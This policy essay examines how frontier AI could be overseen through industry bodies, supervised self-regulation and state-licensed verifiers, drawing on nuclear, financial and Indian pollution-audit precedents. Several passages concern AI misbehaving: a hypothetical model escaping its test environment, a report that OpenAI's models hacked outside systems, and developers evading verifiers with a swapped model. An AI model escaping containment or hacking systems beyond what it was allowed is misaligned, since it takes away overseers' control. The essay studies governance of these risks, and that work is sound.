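American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room from experience. Team members watch operators at work, interview staff and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere.

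INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and keeps the grade from the public, but the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the industry.

Insurance also gives operators a financial reason to care about safety. Their mutual insurance company, which covers damage to plants, takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. For damage to the public, Thomas puts the cover available from private insurers at only $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, federal law makes the operators of all the other reactors contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor, so each operator has a direct interest in how its competitors behave.

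The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, has been most effective when backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) power to close a plant. In March 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years to little effect. During the shutdown, INPO's president told the owner's directors that the company's leadership had to change, and its two top executives soon left.

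American nuclear plants have become much safer since 1979. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By the early 2000s the average was less than one. Over the same period, plants' output rose from less than 60 percent of capacity to about 90 percent.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, companies redesigned control rooms, and operators gained experience. Many plants later passed to specialised companies that earned more when their reactors ran without interruption. Unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare, because every operator joined INPO at about the same time. INPO also misses things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither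 INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

### What made the difference

| | FINRA | Responsible Care, before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to join? | Yes, by law | Only to belong to the trade association | Not by law, but all operators have |
| Who inspects them? | FINRA's staff | The companies themselves | INPO's staff and engineers from rival plants |
| What happens to a bad performer? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Usually nothing | Embarrassment and higher premiums |
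| Who can step in? | The SEC | Environmental agencies, but only for breaches of the law | The NRC, which can close a plant |

INPO has milder formal penalties than FINRA, so strict punishment does not seem essential to self-policing. INPO's members had much more reason than FINRA's to fear one another's mistakes. They were also mostly regional monopolies in 1979, so they could share what they learned without losing customers. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

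AI developers might police one another, as nuclear operators do, if each believed that a disaster at one company would bring a ban on all of them. A credible threat of prohibition could therefore make self-regulation work better. It would help more with dramatic accidents, such as a model escaping during testing, than with a steady stream of fraud by users. Like pollution, such fraud harms outsiders, and the public may never connect it with a particular developer.

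### The June order on early access

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a voluntary scheme in which developers show powerful models to the government before release. Roll Call (2026) reported that the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency had to develop the tests for determining which models qualify. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the NSA makes the final decision on each model.

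A developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials must protect the developer's secrets. Their assessments can build on work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with major developers.

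The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted. Yet ten days later the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, according to Thomas. A developer that volunteered a model for review could reasonably wonder whether officials would use the findings against it.

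An official confirmed that the administration had finished the detailed framework by August 3, but would not describe its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework's reported exclusion of open-weight models is strange, because 30 days of warning is most useful when nobody can withdraw the model after release. Foreign developers might well have ignored the invitation, but American ones could have accepted it.

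### Google's plan and the Treasury's draft

OpenAI published its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the same day as the order. Anthropic and Google also published proposals in June. Thomas reports that OpenAI wanted to build a federal system around CAISI's expertise, while Google adopted the FINRA model and called its version a "FARO".

In an essay on July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, developed the idea of an industry body that polices its own members. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception, working with government laboratories on national security. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to undergo them before its developer could offer it in the United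 States. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of the open-source community.

Kahn lists an unusual range of supporters, from Microsoft's Satya Nadella to David Sacks, who generally opposes regulation of technology. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called the plan "thoughtful". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. Without a timetable, companies could keep finding reasons why the tests weren't ready.

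Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent regulator would vet frontier models and report to the SEC. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising such bodies, but Thomas points out that it has neither the technical expertise nor the security clearances to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. The administration did not publish the draft. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by late September an executive order to create a federally supervised body had failed to win enough support among officials.

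### A standards body without a supervisor

On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

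According to Stan, the three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the new plan has none. They also haven't explained how the body would enforce its standards. Without a law, it could not make other developers join, and it would have little power over a founder that decided to leave. It would therefore be closer to early Responsible Care than to FINRA, although certified outside auditors would be an improvement on companies grading themselves.

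### The Joint Commitment

On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed a short document known both as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each should have:

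1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which hears from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

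Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment. The monitoring software should detect it, the internal team should find out why the barrier failed, and the auditor should test the repair. If managers wanted to skip the repair to meet a launch date, people who don't report to them would tell the board committee. This last step addresses a real problem. The New York Times had reported that same day that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

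But each company chooses its own auditor and directors, and the companies do not inspect one another as nuclear operators do. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text acknowledges that laws might eventually follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

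Every signatory except Anthropic has published at least one open-weight model, so the accord does reach some open development. No Chinese developer signed.

### Thomas's design for a supervised body

The most detailed plan comes from Thomas, a recent Harvard law graduate who proposed a FINRA for AI in April and revised the design in July. Congress would require membership in the body for every American company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) calculations. A new supervisor, built from part of CAISI, would approve the body's rules. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the body's response was inadequate.

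Inspectors would examine how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release, including models they use only internally. Each member would also have safety officers, who might need a licence from the industry body to sign off on tests. Officers could lose their licence for approving a false result, but if they were fired for refusing to approve one, they could use the licence at another company. Together the officers would form a committee that could report directly to the board, so they could raise a warning even if an employer wanted to ignore it.

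| | Who governs | Who pays | Strongest sanction | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Federal agencies | Government | None | Reportedly not covered |
| Hassabis's plan | Independent experts, open-source representatives and probably companies | Mostly the industry | Exclusion from the American market, once tests are compulsory | A voice on the board |
| Treasury-backed draft | An independent body under the SEC | Not public | Not public | Not public |
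| Standards Authority | Not settled, but no government oversight | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Joint Commitment | Each company's own board | Each company | None | No separate rules reported |
| Thomas's design | A board with an independent majority, under a federal supervisor | A levy on computing power | Large fines or suspension of a model, imposed by the supervisor | Federal registry, with no seat for foreign developers or companies that only deploy models |

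Hassabis and Thomas differ most on open models. A representative on Hassabis's board could object if the large companies wrote tests that only a closed model could pass. Under Thomas's plan, companies that deploy open models from the federal registry would have no vote in the industry body. Thomas has a good reason to exclude Chinese developers, since Congress would never let them help test American hacking tools. But American universities and hosting sites could help write general rules without seeing secret results, so that reason doesn't apply to them.

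### Keeping the industry from controlling its overseer

The most obvious danger is capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that oversees it. FINRA guards against this by having 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, but if the industry governors vote together, they need only two of the others for a majority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that public members can also gradually acquire new conflicts of interest.

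In April, Thomas wanted to give every member company a seat. The July version has member companies elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no single company can easily push rules that suit it. New independent governors would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. This should produce independent governors whom the companies respect, but it also lets half of the industry governors block any critic they dislike. It would be safer to let the industry governors object publicly and leave the decision to the independent ones.

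Funding creates a similar problem. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry money for AI tests to the credit ratings that banks bought for their own bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes paying the people who define "safe" entirely with money from outside the industry and spending the companies' money on shared testing equipment. Thomas instead proposes a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. That way, no developer could threaten to stop paying over a result it disliked. However, the levy would not be fully independent of developers, because Google and Microsoft are large suppliers of computing power and also build AI models.

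Even good governors need information and effective penalties. Outside testers currently see only what a developer chooses to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement that covers one release. A law could guarantee access, but a body that held unreleased models from every leading company would be an exceptional target for spies. Penalties would also have to be much larger than those brokers pay. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and a $100 million fine would be only 0.005 percent of that. Suspending a profitable model would be a much harsher penalty than a fine of that size.

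### Would the rules keep competitors out?

In September the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Existing companies could write rules that only they can afford to follow. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train, so the cost of compliance would deter few newcomers. This is convincing for a company that plans to train such a model from scratch, but less so for one that wants to adapt an existing model cheaply.

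A membership threshold set too low would make small companies pay for inspections they don't need, while one set too high would miss dangerous models built with less computing power, for example through distillation. Thomas admits that the amount of training is a poor measure of danger and would have the supervisor replace it with a test of what models can do. Members would have no vote on the threshold because they would be tempted to set it to their own advantage.

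Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products may be breaking it, even if they do so for safety. Congress could grant an exemption, as it has for brokers. Until then, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from competition law. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed the agreed standards. That would give the Standards Authority some of the power it now lacks, though a developer with few government customers could still refuse to follow the standards.

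### Constitutional limits on private regulators

American courts restrict how much coercive power Congress can give to a private body. A government agency must keep the final say, which is why the SEC approves FINRA's rules. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case, since a company that cannot operate without membership could go out of business in the meantime.

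The body that regulates American horse racing has had similar trouble. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against it because the Federal Trade Commission, which supervises it, could not change the body's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, but opponents then challenged the body's enforcement powers.

More government control satisfies the courts but slows self-regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that this has already happened in finance. An early SEC chairman wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. After gaps appeared in the exchanges' self-policing, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency now approves or reviews far more of what self-regulatory bodies do. Cato argues that an AI body that wrote rules, tested models and punished companies would end up the same way.

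The Cato Institute would split the job among several specialised bodies. One might test models for hacking ability, supervised by the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks, supervised by the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. The private bodies would test models and suggest repairs, but only government could impose penalties or block a release. This division would fit the courts' concerns better than one powerful organisation would, and agencies that already understand a danger could supervise the testers more competently. But developers of general-purpose models would have more work, since they might have to satisfy all the bodies.

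Thomas values a private board for a different reason. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the politics of the party in power. Governors with long, staggered terms, whom only the board could dismiss, would be harder to pressure. But a president could still pressure the board through the supervisor, which approves its rules and budget. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor can edit rules and have courts settle disputes.

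Whoever makes the decision, a developer will want the right to appeal. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress could let some models operate under temporary safeguards while a case continues. This would work for a closed model, because its developer could still shut it down after losing the appeal. An open model would have to wait for the final ruling, which would have almost no effect if the developer had already published the weights.

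## Independent verifiers chosen by the state

A state can also leave inspection to private firms that belong to neither the government nor the AI industry. California passed a law of this kind in September 2026. The state decides which firms are qualified, and the firms do technical work that few governments have the staff for. But a company under inspection usually chooses and pays its inspector. Economists have tested what happens when someone else does both, though in Indian factories rather than AI laboratories.

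### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published the idea behind the law in 2019. In the latest version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that legislatures cannot write technical rules fast enough for AI. Industry standards bodies have more expertise but would end up settling questions, such as what counts as discrimination, that Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to decide.

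They would therefore have governments set the goals and private verifiers work out the methods. Suppose a government wants to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons:

1. The government sets the outcome. It might demand high confidence that a model gives such groups no extra help, even when skilled testers try to get round its safeguards.
2. Private verifiers develop their own tests and apply for licences. A panel of experts decides whose tests are good enough.
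3. By a set date, every developer of a frontier model, open or closed, must hire a licensed verifier. It can choose among them and switch later.
4. The government keeps checking the verifiers' results, and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fall short.

Verifiers would compete on cost and efficiency but not, in theory, on leniency, since each would have to reach the same outcome to keep its licence. Officials would oversee perhaps five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 companies, and verifiers would have a reason to report rivals that cheated. A verifier could also hold licences in several countries, so the United States and China could set different goals and still accept some of the same verifiers.

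Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three developers would have too few customers to keep several verifiers in business. Only a handful of American companies build frontier models. They also warn that the scheme fails if the government doesn't supervise the verifiers. Credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the American aviation regulator had too little money to supervise Boeing's checks on its own aircraft.

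### The legal protection that disappeared

California's SB 813 at first offered AI developers legal protection in return for accepting inspection. Under the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a complete defence in court unless the harm was intentional. *A Market for AI Regulation?*, by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, presents such a market as a possible "race to the top" in safety standards. Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers.

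In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a race to the bottom, because certifiers would compete for customers and could win them most easily by lowering the standard. In the staff's example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because what they found might later help to prove that they had caused harm on purpose.

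Consumer lawyers and a children's advocacy group also objected, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection. It later shrank further, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the committees' analyses show:

| Version | Who designates verifiers | What an assessment does for a developer in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Defeats all claims for injury or damage, except for intentional misconduct |
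| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney General | Creates a presumption that the developer took care, which evidence can overturn |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | Counts as evidence but does not settle the case |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Counts as evidence but does not settle the case |

The final law also omits the commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The law instead relies on working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

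Legislators were right to remove the protection, because a certificate from a lenient verifier could have left injured people with nobody to sue. But removing it also took away developers' main reason to seek an assessment, and legislators did not make assessments mandatory instead.

### What California's law requires

The full text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how firms can become independent verification organisations. An applicant must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system or model and explain its measures and methods. The agency must also consider whether the applicant has expert staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. A company may pay a verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

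The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending the designation of verifiers that ignore proper standards, mislead the agency, have conflicts of interest, keep poor records, let their cybersecurity lapse, or otherwise act in ways that cast doubt on their honesty or competence. Each verifier must report yearly on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence, starting at least 12 months after its designation. If the agency uses all the time it is allowed, the first reports will not arrive before 2029.

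This law does not require developers to hire a verifier, so a company can release a model in California that no outsider has examined without being punished under it. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone else to offer AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 does not require companies to accept an inspection either.

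There are also few firms to choose from. Business groups opposing AB 1405 called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report friendlier to regulation, concludes that California must strengthen the field. A voluntary scheme could give new firms time to learn before anyone depends on them, but those firms may find few customers.

### Virginia, Illinois and Congress

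Virginia acted earlier than California but did less, since its law so far only creates a study. In April 2026 Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a law directing the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for independent verifiers (Fathom, 2026). According to the Transparency Coalition, the commission must also recommend legislation for licensing them, which could reach legislators in early 2027. The law does not license verifiers, set safety standards or require anything of developers.

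Unlike California, Illinois has a new law that requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, open their records to it and publish a summary of its findings. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law and has good internal controls, rather than testing whether its models are dangerous. The developer also chooses the auditor.

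Under the Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, the federal testing centre CAISI would license verifiers, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

### Why an inspector might lie

Suppose a verifier has ten clients and makes a profit of $100,000 a year from each. One client's model fails its tests. If the verifier reports the failure, the client will switch to another verifier, and this one will lose $100,000 a year. If the verifier lies, it keeps the client, but it loses its designation and its entire $1 million annual profit if the state finds out.

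Honesty is more profitable than lying only if the chance of a lie being discovered is above 10 percent. For a verifier with two clients, the chance would have to be above 50 percent, because it has much less other business to lose. A market with few developers is therefore bad for honesty as well as for competition. If clients could not choose their verifier, an honest report would cost the verifier nothing, and without bribes even a small chance of discovery would make lying unprofitable.

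The Transparency Coalition points out that accounting firms stake their reputations when they approve a company's books. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. But the risk of ruin had not made Andersen careful enough to protect Enron's investors, who lost their money before the firm collapsed.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Factories hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to the state pollution board. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, required its teams to be recertified every two years, and let the board disqualify firms that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile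 plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 factories under the new system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes:

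- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

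The old system produced very misleading reports. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors favoured numbers just under the limit, which probably attracted less attention from the board than a string of perfect results would have.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29 percent | About 5 percent |
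| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19 percent | 14 percent |

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen them. This suggests the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

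Factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

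The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions in pollution. They also had the most to fear, since the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or other utilities at about a tenth of the factories. Honest reports would probably have achieved much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

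Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The auditors were paid with money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test who would pay in a permanent system.

### The PIP breast implants

Inspectors can also fail because the company deceives them. In Europe, makers of many medical devices need a certificate from a private "notified body". A national government designates these bodies, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that certifies it. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone.

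Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV's inspectors visited PIP eight times, always by appointment. They did not test the implants or examine the company's business records, and PIP's staff hid evidence of the fraud before each visit. French officials discovered it in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then roughly 300,000 women around the world had received them. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had signs of a problem. Newer EU rules require a surprise inspection at least once every five years.

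An AI developer could do much the same by giving a verifier a well-behaved version of a model and releasing another. The swap would be easy to detect in an open-weight model, because anyone could compare the digital fingerprint of the published file with the fingerprint of the file the verifier tested. With a closed model, the verifier would need continuing access to the developer's servers, or chips that can prove which model they are running.

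### What California took from Gujarat

| | Gujarat experiment | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Is inspection compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the inspector? | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays the inspector? | A central fund | The developer may |
| Can the fee depend on the result? | Only on how accurate it is | No |
| Who repeats the tests? | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | Nobody has to |
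| Who can act on a bad result? | The pollution board, which can close a factory | No agency under this law, though a court may consider it |

California's ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the most direct way of buying a favorable report, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different verifier the next year. The rules on qualifications, records and conflicts of interest are sensible, but they closely resemble the safeguards that had failed in Gujarat before the experiment began.

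The agency still has time to improve the scheme. The law sets minimum criteria, so the agency could probably refuse to designate a verifier that would not let others repeat a sample of its tests. Randomly assigning verifiers to developers would be much harder, because a developer that disliked its verifier could go without one. Illinois is a better place to try random assignment because large developers there must be audited, but legislators would have to change the state's law.

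The Assembly committee reports that in June the AI developer Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they would not depend financially on any one developer. Pooling the money would help only if the developers that contributed had no say in which evaluator they got.

### Who pays to verify an open model

SB 813 does not mention open-weight models, so a verifier could assess one if somebody paid for the assessment. Alibaba could easily pay to have its Qwen models assessed, but a volunteer project with no revenue could not. Such a project would also fall far below the $500 million threshold in Illinois.

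Businesses that use the model could pay, but each would prefer that another did. Suppose an assessment costs $500,000 and would be worth $50,000 to each of 50 companies. The total benefit would be $2.5 million, but a company that paid alone would lose $450,000 while the other 49 benefited for free. If they split the cost, each would pay $10,000. A hosting site or trade association could collect the money, or the public could pay, as in Thomas's proposed registry of open models. Public funding makes sense because one assessment serves everyone who downloads the same file.

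Open models also make it easier to check the verifier's work. A second laboratory can download the model and repeat the tests without asking the developer, and the file stays the same between tests, unlike a factory's smoke. Universities could do for open models what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, at little cost beyond that of the tests.

### What a verifier can say about modified copies

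A report on an open model applies only to the file that was assessed. Once someone fine-tunes the model, its safeguards may be gone, and the report no longer describes how it behaves. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have required certifiers to specify which updates needed a new certificate. That rule works for a developer that controls its own updates, but it is impractical for the millions of models on Hugging Face. If 1 percent of 3 million models needed a new assessment at $50,000 each, the assessments would cost $1.5 billion. Verifiers would have to concentrate on the copies that businesses deploy.

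Verifiers can still learn about copies that nobody has made yet by attacking the original themselves. A verifier could spend $10,000 fine-tuning a model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI itself did with gpt-oss, and then measure how much it helped novices with a biological weapon. This would reveal much more about misuse than testing whether the original refuses, because people who want to misuse the model will remove its refusals. But the finding would hold only for the methods and budget that the verifier tried. Someone else might later spend more, find a better technique or give the model information it lacked.

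The timing of the assessment matters most if a government intends to act on it. Amodei did not say in July what should happen to a model that fails mandatory tests, but an essay from June, which the Assembly committee quotes, called for outside testing of frontier models and for the authorities to block or reverse the release of any that fell short. The authorities can reverse the release of a closed model, but the verifier would have to attack an open one before publication because, as Hadfield and Clark concede, governments will struggle to impose rules on bad actors once the weights have spread.
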